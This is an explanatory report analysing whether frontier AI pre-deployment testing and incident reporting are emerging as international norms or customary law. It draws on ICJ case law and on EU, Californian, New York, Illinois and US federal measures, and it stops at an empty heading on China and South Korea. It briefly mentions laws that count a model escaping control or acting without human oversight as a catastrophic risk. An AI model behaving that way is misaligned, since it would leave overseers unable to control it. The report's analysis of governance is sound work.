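# Identifying emerging international norms on frontier AI from national laws and company frameworks

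## What it means to call an AI safety measure an international norm

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies build them. Since 2023, governments and these companies have produced many laws, bills, codes, declarations and policies meant to limit the most severe risks. Two measures recur: testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and reporting serious safety failures to an authority. Some policy reports from 2026 treat this repetition as a sign of international convergence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "an emerging global baseline", and the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) argues that major powers, including the United States and China, are converging on such safeguards.

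The word "norm" can mean a habit among companies or law that binds every state, so whether an AI safety measure is an international norm depends a good deal on the definition.

### The measures themselves

Most legal definitions of frontier AI set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOPs). The law's duties apply to models above that threshold. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), puts the South Korean and Chinese thresholds at roughly 10²⁶ operations. The European Union sets a lower threshold and, as CSIS notes, can also designate smaller models directly. Two laws on "frontier AI" may therefore cover different models.

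A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and 20 of them signed commitments on the subject in Seoul in May 2024. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish one.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Testers might check whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or break into a computer network without help. The tester may be the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has voluntary agreements with five developers to examine their models before release.

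Incident reporting is easy to confuse with information sharing and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading developers, separates the three and regards the confusion as a core obstacle to building good channels. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides of a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. For example, a company is sharing information when it warns a rival about a new way to get past safeguards, and reporting an incident when it tells a regulator that someone has stolen its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). People also use "incident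 reporting" for a notice from one government to another, which is a different act.

### Five things "norm" can mean

In the loosest sense, a norm is what most companies in a field do. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, call the standards and protocols of non-state actors "small n" norms, and reserve "big N" for norms that governments promote for the conduct of states. An agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum is a "small n" norm. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and that the details of how the agreement is used are unclear. Such an agreement applies only to the firms that signed it. A developer that drops a common practice does not break an international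 norm in the legal sense, though it may lose standing with customers or regulators, and may break a contract or national law that requires the practice.

Diplomats tend to use "norm" to mean a political expectation between governments. The clearest statement of this concerns cyberspace. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), by experts from 25 states, describes norms as voluntary, non-binding standards that reflect "the expectations of the international community". It adds that norms do not seek to prohibit action that international law otherwise allows, so a state can breach one without breaking the law. Sweijs and Romansky observe that breaking a norm may attract condemnation, but that other states often have few tools to punish it. They also describe "norm signalling", where a government professes a norm for the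 sake of its reputation without changing its conduct.

Even in that field, voluntary expectations are hard to separate from law. An earlier group of experts wrote eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that the 2015 group gave international law its own agenda item, apart from norms, but still finds a "confluence of voluntary expectations and mandatory rules" in the process.

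Soft law consists of non-binding texts meant to guide behaviour, such as declarations, codes of conduct and most United Nations resolutions. It overlaps with political expectation, since the eleven cyber norms are both. But governments can expect something of each other that no text records, and some texts exist without anyone expecting them to be followed. One example of soft law is *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. It offers 29 criteria for describing an AI incident and lets each country fit them to its own law. A government that ignores them commits no legal wrong, though it may have to explain itself to its peers.

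A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it. A state that breaches it is legally responsible to the other parties, which can demand that it stop and make good the damage. *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, a Just Security essay in a symposium on AI and international law, lists unilateral sanctions and countermeasures among the remedies for wrongs involving AI, but concedes that enforcement mechanisms in international law are "notoriously scarce". Legal responsibility matters even where no court or police force can enforce it, because it changes what other states may lawfully do in response. A treaty affects companies mostly through the national laws that their governments pass to implement it.

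Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten and exists where states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The standard guide is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. Custom binds all states except those that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. States can also develop a "particular" custom that applies only among a few of them. A breach of custom carries the same legal responsibility as a breach of treaty.

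A customary rule can be law without being codified, which is why people can disagree in good faith about whether a given one exists. Sweijs and Romansky draw on work in which social norms become legal ones only once someone codifies them. That account fits treaties and statutes well enough, but it doesn't explain how custom becomes law.

### Wording the rule first

The claim that "pre-deployment testing is becoming a norm" is too vague to be true or false. To be checked against evidence, it has to specify who must do what, and for whom. The GCSP commentary describes a shared instinct that dangers should be "tested for, by someone, before a model ships". That may be a fair description of the mood, but a rule would also have to specify who must do the testing and whether anyone would be in the wrong if no test took place.

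Small changes of wording produce quite different rules:

| Candidate rule | Who owes the duty | To whom | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test their models before release | Developers, if anyone | Nobody in international law | Records of companies' tests |
| States must require developers to test before release | Each state | Other states | Compulsory testing laws in many states, and signs that those states think they owe such laws to others |
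| States must notify other states of serious incidents | A state that learns of an incident | Other states, above all those in danger | Notices that governments have actually sent, and protests when one kept silent |

If every leading developer tested every model but no government required it, the first sentence in the table would be true, but the second, which is about what states must do, would have no support. The voluntary American agreements come close to this situation. They show that the government wants to see models before release, but not that it considers itself obliged to make developers hand them over.

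Even if every country copied California's S.B. 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" such as the theft of model weights, governments would have no obligation to report incidents to each other. Developers would report to a domestic authority, and a country could keep an alarming report to itself without departing from the common pattern. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that reporting requirements are emerging in regulation but that "no operational criteria exist" for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling. After reviewing S.B. 53, the EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the practice of other industries, they proposed eight criteria of their own.

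A claim of custom can also be either that states may regulate AI companies on their territory or that they must. A national testing law is good evidence that the state thinks it may, which hardly anyone disputes. But the text often doesn't show whether the state thinks international law requires it to regulate. A government might legislate because its voters are worried, or because it hopes to prevent something stricter. A claim that custom requires regulation therefore needs evidence that states legislated because they believed they were legally obliged to.

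But the more exactly a rule is worded, the fewer states will turn out to follow it. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, between the United Kingdom and Norway, the International Court of Justice considered a supposed rule that a state could close off a bay with a line of at most ten miles. Some states used ten miles and others used a different limit, so the Court held that the ten-mile rule had not become a general rule of international law. Incident reporting raises the same problem. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the EU code use tiered deadlines that depend on severity. That evidence doesn't support a norm of reporting within 72 hours, but it might support a norm of reporting promptly.

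Time limits are only one of the variables. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists others, including who submits and who receives reports, what types of incident count, how far a risk must have materialised, and how the duty is enforced. If we ignore all of these details, including time limits, nearly every jurisdiction with a reporting rule would agree, but only on a duty to report something to somebody at some point, which would settle few disputes.

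The United Nations conclusions on custom recognize that states may agree a rule exists while disputing its precise content, and they call for comparing only instances of conduct that are comparable. For frontier AI, this suggests testing a modest wording first (states must require some pre-release evaluation of the most capable models) and adding detail only where the evidence supports it.

### Why the label matters

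Customary international law appeals to people worried about AI because it would apply even to states that had signed no treaty, including any that host a major developer. Treaties take years, and a state that dislikes one can stay out.

Mistaking a safety measure for customary international law can harm a government that relies on the mistake. If it believes that every state already has a duty to require testing, it may see no need to use its bargaining power to get that duty into a treaty, and the treaty may then omit it. It may also respond to another state's inaction with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are excused only by the other state's prior breach. If the duty never existed, there was no breach, and the countermeasures are unlawful.

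Overclaiming a norm also provokes states to deny it. When states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, the article *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or Much Ado About Nothing* (2017) raised the possibility that a successful ban might come to bind states outside it through customary international law. The UK government said it would not join the treaty and would not accept any claim that it could develop customary law binding on non-parties. A joint statement of the five permanent members of the Security Council, which the UK government also published, went further and denied that the treaty "set any new standards or norms", wording that covers political norms as well as legal ones.

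States have a legal incentive to object this early. On the United Nations account of the exception for objectors, a state must object before the rule has formed, ideally as early as possible. A government that does not want a duty to require testing therefore has reason to protest as soon as others call that duty an "emerging norm". If enough governments protest, the rule never forms, so an advocate who announces custom too soon can help prevent it by provoking opposition.

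There is still a decent argument for talking about political norms early. Sweijs and Romansky describe Finnemore and Sikkink's theory that a norm spreads quickly once a critical number of key actors has accepted it, because acceptance by some makes it more appealing to the rest. If this theory is right, telling governments that their peers already require testing could help to make it true. But this argument does not help establish a legal norm, and the International Law Commission cautions that writers do not always distinguish the law as it is from the law as they would like it to be.

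Thorough documentation may not settle a claim that a measure is an international norm. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of custom in armed conflict with 161 rules and a large compendium of the practice behind them. John Bellinger and William Haynes, then the senior lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments, contested the study in a letter to the Red Cross's president, published as Bellinger and Haynes (2007). According to EJIL: Talk!'s *The United States’ Practical Approach to Identifying Customary Law of Armed Conflict*, the United States and some other governments praised the compendium but objected to how the Red Cross had derived the rules from the material.

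## How international law tests a claim of custom

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) lists the kinds of law that the Court applies to disputes between states, including custom, which it describes as "a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers test separately for the practice and for its acceptance as law, which they call opinio juris. The United Nations conclusions of 2018 require both, so a habitual practice is not custom unless states accept it as law, and a legal conviction is "mere aspiration" without practice to support it.

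The sixteen conclusions and their commentaries amount to a procedure in which an analyst decides whose conduct counts, assesses each state's record, asks whether enough of the relevant states behave alike, and then asks separately whether they do so as a matter of law. The conclusions are not binding, but they were well received. According to a meeting record of the International Law Commission, the United States called the text "an impressive draft".

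### Whose conduct counts

States make custom, with some contribution from international organisations. The practice of any branch of a state counts. Under the United Nations conclusions, a statute, a court decision and a ministry's guidance to the private sector are all state practice. The agreements under which a US federal body examines developers' models therefore qualify, even though they are voluntary. California's and New York's laws also qualify, but a central government's practice usually carries more weight than that of a federation's units.

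The European Union is difficult to count in a survey of state practice. Where member states have transferred some of their powers to an organisation, its practice can count as theirs, and it generally carries more weight the more members the organisation acts for. An author can defensibly count the EU AI Act as one instance of practice or as twenty-seven if they say which, but counting each member's implementing law in addition to the Act would inflate the total.

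Companies can't create custom. The commentary lists transnational corporations among the actors whose conduct is "neither creative nor expressive" of it. Their conduct matters only if it prompts or records what governments do, so a company's safety framework can at most help identify a relevant act of a state.

Other states also have to know about the conduct. If a government examined every model before release but told nobody, the examinations would not count toward custom until other states learned of them. This could make it harder for incident reporting between governments to become custom, since a state may well prefer to report alarming incidents in confidence.

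### Reading one state's record

State practice can be physical or verbal. Statutes, enforcement, diplomatic notes, votes and pleadings in court all count, and the United Nations conclusions don't rank them in advance. Doing nothing can also count, but only when a state deliberately holds back, so a country with no AI developers doesn't contribute to state practice merely by having no testing law.

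The weight given to state practice depends on context. How officials and courts apply a law may matter more than its text, and a minister's considered statement counts for more than a junior official's casual remark. Practice that burdens a state, or goes against its clear interests, is better evidence that the state thinks international law requires it. By that standard, a law requiring frontier AI testing is weak evidence if the country has no frontier developer, because the law places almost no burden on it.

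The researcher then has to assemble the state's whole record, including the practice of organs that weaken the argument. If a legislature requires testing but the executive announces that it won't enforce the requirement, the state's practice may carry less weight as evidence of a general practice. A few contradictions don't disqualify a record, though. In the *Fisheries* case, the ICJ gave little weight to some uncertainties in Norway's practice because it covered a long period in which the facts had varied a great deal.

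### How many states, and how quickly

A practice is general when it is widespread, representative and consistent. The number of states required varies because some rules apply more often than others. Every state conducts diplomacy, so a rule about diplomacy needs wide support. For rarer activities, under the United Nations commentary, the relevant states are those that had an opportunity to apply the rule, and a fairly small number might suffice if other states' inaction also shows that they accept the practice as law. This is important for AI because only a few countries host frontier developers.

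Any assessment of whether a practice is general must include "specially affected" states, which are those most involved in an activity or most likely to feel a rule's effects. The commentary's example is foreign investment, where both the countries that export capital and the countries that receive it count. For frontier AI, the United States and China are obvious candidates because developers work there. But the investment example suggests a longer list, since a country that builds no models may still suffer a cyberattack or epidemic that a badly tested model makes possible. The commentary also warns that the term doesn't refer to a state's power. American practice on model testing matters because the companies are on American territory, and it would matter as much if a small country hosted them.

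Time is the least demanding requirement. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that neighbours had to divide the seabed along an "equidistance" line, every point of which is equally far from both coasts. A 1958 convention contained this method, but West Germany had not joined it. Because West Germany's coast curves inward, the method would have left it a small share. The convention had been in force for less than five years. The Court said that so short a time did not in itself rule out a new custom, but that state practice during that time, including the practice of specially affected states, had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform".

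Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance. The Court discounted these for three reasons. Over half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon would, so they were presumably applying a treaty. There was "not a shred of evidence" that the other states thought custom obliged them to use equidistance. Nearly all the boundaries ran between coasts that faced each other across water, which raises different problems from a boundary between neighbours on the same shore. The Court held, by eleven votes to six, that equidistance was not obligatory.

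The same judgment also supports the other side, because it shows that one government can start a custom and that the custom can grow fast. The Court traced the legal doctrine of the continental shelf to a proclamation by President Truman in September 1945, which other states took up within a relatively short time. But Truman was claiming rights over the seabed that other states had to respect or dispute. A national law requiring domestic companies to test their models imposes no obligation on other states, so they can ignore it without conceding anything.

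A customary rule can exist even if states sometimes break it. In *Nicaragua* (1986), which concerned American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, the ICJ had to identify the customary rules on force and intervention, which states often break. As the United Nations commentary records, the Court thought it enough that states' conduct was generally consistent with the rules and that states treated departures as breaches. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule. For example, a government that allowed an untested model onto the market and claimed a national security exception would support a duty to test, while one that denied having any such duty would undermine it. This reasoning applies only to a rule that states already recognise, so it can't be used to dismiss inconsistent practice while the rule's existence is still in question.

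### Why legal belief needs separate proof

Under the United Nations conclusions, a researcher cannot infer that states believe they have to do something just because many of them do it. The same document may serve as evidence of both practice and belief, but the researcher has to examine it separately for each.

The classic warning against inferring a custom from inaction is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that only a ship's own state could bring such a case, and pointed out that other states had rarely done so. The Permanent Court of International Justice, predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), answered that this showed only that states had often abstained. Abstention could support a custom only if the states had been conscious of a duty to abstain.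 The ICJ quoted this reasoning in 1969 and found it applicable "almost word for word" to the North Sea boundaries. The same reasoning would apply to AI, since a government may never have allowed the release of an untested frontier model only because no developer wanted to release one without testing.

The *Right of Passage* case of 1960 is closer still to the voluntary testing agreements. Portugal claimed a customary right to move troops across Indian territory to reach its enclaves, and argued that the authorities had always granted permission. The Court replied that the need for permission counted against the claim, because whoever grants permission can also refuse it. However regular a practice is, it doesn't create a duty if states feel free to drop it, and a government whose agreements with developers are voluntary is free to drop them.

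The clearest evidence that a state accepts a practice as customary law is a public statement on its behalf that custom requires, permits or forbids the practice. Legislation is harder to use. The United Nations commentary calls it "most often the product of political choices", but valuable where the state has specified that a law gives effect to custom. A sentence to that effect in the explanatory notes to an AI bill would be stronger evidence than several more bills without one. Obeying a treaty or a domestic law does not by itself show that a state accepts a customary rule. A regulator may, for example, collect incident reports only because its parliament requires it to. A state's statement at the time that no international duty exists can cancel the effect of practice that would otherwise support one.

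### Silence and objection

Advocates of a norm sometimes point out that nobody has protested against it. Under the United Nations conclusions, silence counts as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction and the silent state knew of the practice and had the time and ability to respond. France lost the *Lotus* case partly because of such silence. Italian and Belgian courts had earlier tried foreigners over collisions at sea, and neither France nor Germany had protested, as they surely would have done if they had thought the trials unlawful.

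A domestic AI law rarely gives other states a reason to react. When South Korea requires developers to manage risks in its own market, Brazil has no reason to protest, so its silence is not evidence either way on whether it has a legal duty to pass a similar law. But suppose one government demanded, as a legal right, that another notify it of a dangerous incident. If the second government complied and others in the same position did not object, their silence would begin to count as evidence that they accept a duty to notify.

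To qualify for the exception for states that object early, known as the persistent objector rule, a state must also make its position clear, communicate it to other states and repeat it when circumstances require. A speech to a domestic audience is not enough. The objector must prove all this, and if it drops its objection, the customary rule binds it from then on. The conclusions leave open how the doctrine relates to peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which states may not depart.

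The United Nations commentary distinguishes between one state exempting itself from a rule by persistently objecting to it and opposition wide enough to stop the rule from forming. For frontier AI, this distinction may be hard to draw. If two or three states host nearly all the leading developers and one of them openly rejects a duty to require testing, it is hard to call the remaining practice representative. That state may never need the persistent objector doctrine, because its opposition could be enough to stop a rule from forming.

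### Custom within a small group

If a general custom can't be shown, a smaller group of states might still have a "particular" custom. In *Right of Passage* the Court accepted that two states could be enough. The group is usually regional, but under the United Nations commentary it can also be made up of states that share "a common cause, interest or activity". The countries that host frontier developers would seem to fit that description.

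At the International Law Commission, one member doubted whether this non-regional kind of custom was useful without good examples, and feared that it could blur the line between custom and treaty. That worry has some force for AI, because if four governments test models in similar ways and each accepts a duty to the other three to do so, they have something very like an unwritten agreement.

The standard of proof is also higher, because every state in the group must have accepted the practice as law. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, Colombia failed to establish a Latin American custom against Peru because the Court found the practice too inconsistent and too influenced by political expediency. A particular custom creates no duties for states outside the group, so it would not bind a state that later became home to a frontier developer unless that state accepted it too.

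### When national laws add up to a rule, and when they don't

Two cases deal directly with parallel national laws, the evidence that AI policy reports rely on most. The International Court of Justice's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) arose after Italian courts allowed victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany. Germany claimed the immunity that custom gives states in foreign courts. Italy answered that custom now contained an exception for deaths, injuries and damage on the territory of the state where the victim sues. Italy had found ten states with statutes on immunity, and every statute except Pakistan's contained such an exception.

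Nine of the ten statutes contained the exception, but the British and Singaporean ones did not apply it to foreign armed forces, which left seven. The Court observed that the exception originated in cases about road accidents and other insurable risks, which are very different from massacre and forced labour. It granted that none of the statutes expressly distinguished a state's sovereign acts from its commercial ones, which helped Italy. But it declined to decide whether the exception covered sovereign acts in general, and considered only what armed forces do during an armed conflict. On that question, Germany could say that courts in several states had upheld immunity and that, outside Italy, national courts had denied it in only one case, in Greece.

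The ICJ concluded that even Greek practice contradicted Italy's argument. Greece's supreme court had ruled against immunity, but a special supreme court then took the opposite view, the government refused to enforce the first judgment, and the supreme court itself later changed its position. The United Nations commentary uses this passage of the ICJ's judgment as its model of reading practice "as a whole". The United States' statute was also among Italy's seven, yet in 2004 the US government had told the United Nations that extending jurisdiction without regard to the line between sovereign and commercial acts would be contrary to international law. Counting the statute without that statement would have wrongly placed the United States on Italy's side.

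The Court ruled for Germany. The "nine out of ten" figure covered only the states on Italy's list of those that had legislated, so it was not direct evidence about the many that had not. The statutes also agreed on a broader question than the one before the Court. A survey of AI laws can go wrong in the same ways.

In *The Scotia* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court found that parallel national laws had produced an international rule. One night in 1867 the Scotia, a British steamer, collided in mid-Atlantic with the Berkshire, an American sailing ship, which sank. British regulations of 1863 and an American statute of 1864 both required sailing ships to show coloured lights and forbade white ones. The Berkshire had shown a single white light, so the Scotia's officer took her for a distant steamer. The Berkshire's owners argued that a British ship couldn't take advantage of an American statute.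 The Court accepted that "no statute of one or two nations can create obligations for the world". But it found that more than thirty commercial states had accepted the same rules as obligatory by the end of 1864, less than two years after the British regulations, and it treated those rules as the law of the sea.

This worked for several reasons, not all of which apply to AI. One is that the British and American rules were practically identical. AI laws share a vocabulary, but their computing thresholds and reporting deadlines differ.

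More important, the thirty governments had not only passed similar laws at home but also consented to a common rule in a form that other governments could see. Under a British act, any foreign government could declare that it was willing to have the British rules apply to its ships outside British waters, and Britain then issued an order applying them. Britain even treated the American statute as this kind of consent. A foreign government that copied California's S.B. 53 or New York's RAISE Act would not be consenting to a common rule in this way.

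The setting also differed, because two ships that meet at night under different flags need one set of signals, and a captain who invents his own endangers himself. Every maritime state gained from uniform lights, even if it would have picked different ones. Pre-deployment testing doesn't offer the same shared gain, since two countries can run quite different tests without the difference causing an accident, and a government might even hope to attract developers by asking for less. Notices between governments are somewhat more like ships' lights, because sender and recipient both gain from agreeing on what an alarm means.

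*The Scotia* is also a weaker precedent than it first appears. The U.S. Supreme Court had another ground for its decision, since it thought the steamer was blameless under the old maritime law too. The Court limited its finding to vessels of the states that had accepted the rules. It also inferred legal acceptance from governments' assent without asking whether they had acted out of convenience, a question the ICJ would ask a century later. For AI, the useful part of the case is the kind of evidence the Court relied on, namely nearly uniform rules and consent that governments gave to each other.

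### Disputes over the method

Some scholars think the two-part test requires the wrong things. Bin Cheng's *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space* (1965) argued that custom has only one essential element, opinio juris, and that practice is merely evidence of it. On this view, "instant" custom can form as soon as states share a legal conviction. Cheng was writing about principles the General Assembly had declared for the use of space when only two countries were launching satellites, so there was little practice to examine. The idea is attractive for AI because the technology is new, few states are directly involved, and declarations come faster than laws.

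The United Nations commentary says that "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'". Some time must pass for a practice to emerge, and a resolution needs supporting practice. The commentary also notes that states often vote on resolutions for political reasons and usually give them less legal review than treaties. Most AI declarations would fail even under Cheng's theory, because it requires states to express a conviction about the law, and a text that calls its own commitments voluntary expresses the opposite.

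Frederic Kirgis proposed a trade-off in *Custom on a Sliding Scale* (1987). A court needs little separate proof of opinio juris if practice is very frequent and consistent, and little practice if opinio juris is very clear. The more destabilising or morally repugnant the conduct, the more readily courts will let one replace the other. An advocate of AI testing could use this to argue that a rule against engineered pandemics shouldn't have to wait for decades of practice. But this lets a rule's importance make up for missing evidence that states accept it, so people who disagree about its importance will disagree about whether it exists. The United Nations conclusions allow for context but still require both practice and opinio juris.

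Anthea Roberts, in *Traditional and Modern Approaches to Customary International Law* (2001), argued that lawyers had been using one name for two methods. The traditional method infers custom from many instances of practice, while the modern one deduces it from general statements of principle in treaties and declarations and gives less weight to what states actually do. She associated the modern method with human rights and with *Nicaragua*. She recognised that the traditional method can entrench bad practice and that the modern one can produce rules that don't match how states behave. She proposed first identifying which versions of a rule fit the evidence of practice and statements well enough, then using moral principle to choose among them. The Commission accepts deduction more reluctantly, as an aid to be used with caution where a specific rule follows from a general one that states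 already accept. *Pulp Mills* and the duty of due diligence enter the argument about AI through this kind of deduction.

In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubted that custom has much effect on how states behave, and argued that what lawyers call custom is usually states pursuing their interests. States may act alike because their interests happen to coincide, because a powerful state coerces the others, or because pairs of states benefit from cooperating or coordinating. One of their examples was *Paquete Habana* (1900), in which the U.S. Supreme Court drew on *The Scotia* and recognised a custom that spared coastal fishing boats from capture in war. Goldsmith and Posner argued that navies had often left the boats alone because they weren't worth the trouble of capturing, and had seized them when doing so served their interests.

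George Norman and Joel Trachtman answered in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005) that because states deal with each other repeatedly and in many settings, cooperation among a larger group can be rational, and a legal rule can help sustain it. The ICJ had already refused in 1969 to infer law from parallel conduct because states may have other reasons for it, so the second test excludes much of what Goldsmith and Posner complain about. Self-interest doesn't disqualify a practice either. The United Nations commentary excludes practice that states follow "solely" for convenience or expediency, but a state can find a rule useful and still think itself bound by it.

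Their argument is most useful as a starting assumption. Any government with a frontier developer on its territory has its own reasons to want models tested, so we should expect similar laws whether or not custom is forming. Evidence that could distinguish custom from coinciding interests would come from cases where a measure disadvantaged a government in some way and the government still followed it, or at least said that it had to.

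### A checklist for the evidence

These questions apply to any instrument or practice that someone offers as proof of a customary rule on frontier AI:

1. What exactly is the rule, who owes the duty, and to whom?
2. Is this the conduct of a state? If a company acted, which government endorsed the act or reacted to it?
3. Does the state apply the text, and do its other organs act and speak consistently with it?
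4. Which states had an opportunity to follow the rule, and how many of them did?
5. What have the specially affected states done, including those that host no developers but would suffer from a failure?
6. Do the measures match in the details on which the rule depends?
7. Has any government said that international law requires the measure, or would domestic politics, a treaty or plain self-interest explain its conduct equally well?
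8. Has any state objected, and if others stayed silent, did anything call for a reply?

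## National laws and policies on testing before release

Laws on frontier AI set different requirements for developers before a release, and testing is only one of them. One law may require a developer to evaluate its model, while another may only require it to publish a summary of whatever evaluations it chose to run. Tests also cover different risks. Checking whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent is different from checking whether it will insult a head of state, although a survey could classify both as "safety assessment".

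### The European Union's duty to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. Its *Article 55* requires a company that supplies a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

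Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally fall under the duty. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts about 33 models above that threshold. The AI Office can exempt a model above it or add one below it, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in its guide to frontier AI laws.

Article 55 doesn't specify when the evaluation must happen. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, calls for it particularly before a model first goes on the market. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must run a risk process before major decisions such as releasing a new model. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, and signatories should normally bring in independent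 evaluators for each new frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

Companies do not need EU approval before putting a model on sale. Signatories send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. METR says this report is due before release, while Soder and Prović say it is due at release or shortly after. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market.

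The duty to evaluate also depends on whether a model is placed on the market. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and testing before market launch generally fall outside the Act. On his reading, a developer may have no duty under the Act to evaluate a dangerous model that it keeps in-house.

### California, New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client note, treats the three American state laws as versions of one template. California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its most demanding parts until 2028. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as one of more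 than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

None of the three has an explicit testing requirement like Article 55's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* illustrates the template they use instead. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it considers those assessments when deciding to deploy. Before or at release, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under that framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

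METR infers that the assessments themselves are compulsory, because a developer must disclose both the assessments its framework calls for and their results. That seems right, and the developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework. But the developer decides which tests the framework calls for, so it could promise a weak test, run it, publish the result and comply with most of the law without learning much about its model.

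Illinois requires the summaries to cover assessments under the developer's framework, but it doesn't require a framework until 2028. This gap probably matters little in practice, because California already requires one from the same companies.

Two other parts of the Illinois law give the government less control over releases than they appear to. From 2027, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but contains nothing about tests. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer followed its framework and published its reports. METR points out that the audit covers procedure, since the law never directs the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert nevertheless classifies the law as a "testing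 requirement" in its entry *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of RAISE in June 2025, which would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that ban with California's approach.

### US federal policy

No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills would require pre-deployment evaluations, but none had become law by late November 2026.

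The main federal policy is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber capability. The order therefore has no computing threshold, and its tests don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models.

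The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The risks it examines include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the process dates from the Biden administration (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). That it continued after a change of administration is some evidence of settled practice, although neither administration made it compulsory.

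The White House finished its framework by early August but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company submitted its Astra model. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. This secrecy makes the framework weaker evidence of custom.

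In June 2026 the government also showed that it could force a model's withdrawal without a testing law. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then went through a two-week restricted release.

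The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. This may well describe the pressure on companies accurately, but the Commerce order restricted access by foreigners and set no general testing requirement. The Lawfare analysis reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and argues that a proper licensing regime would need action by Congress. A single intervention against one company, with no published standard, is hard to generalise into a rule that other states could follow.

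### China and South Korea

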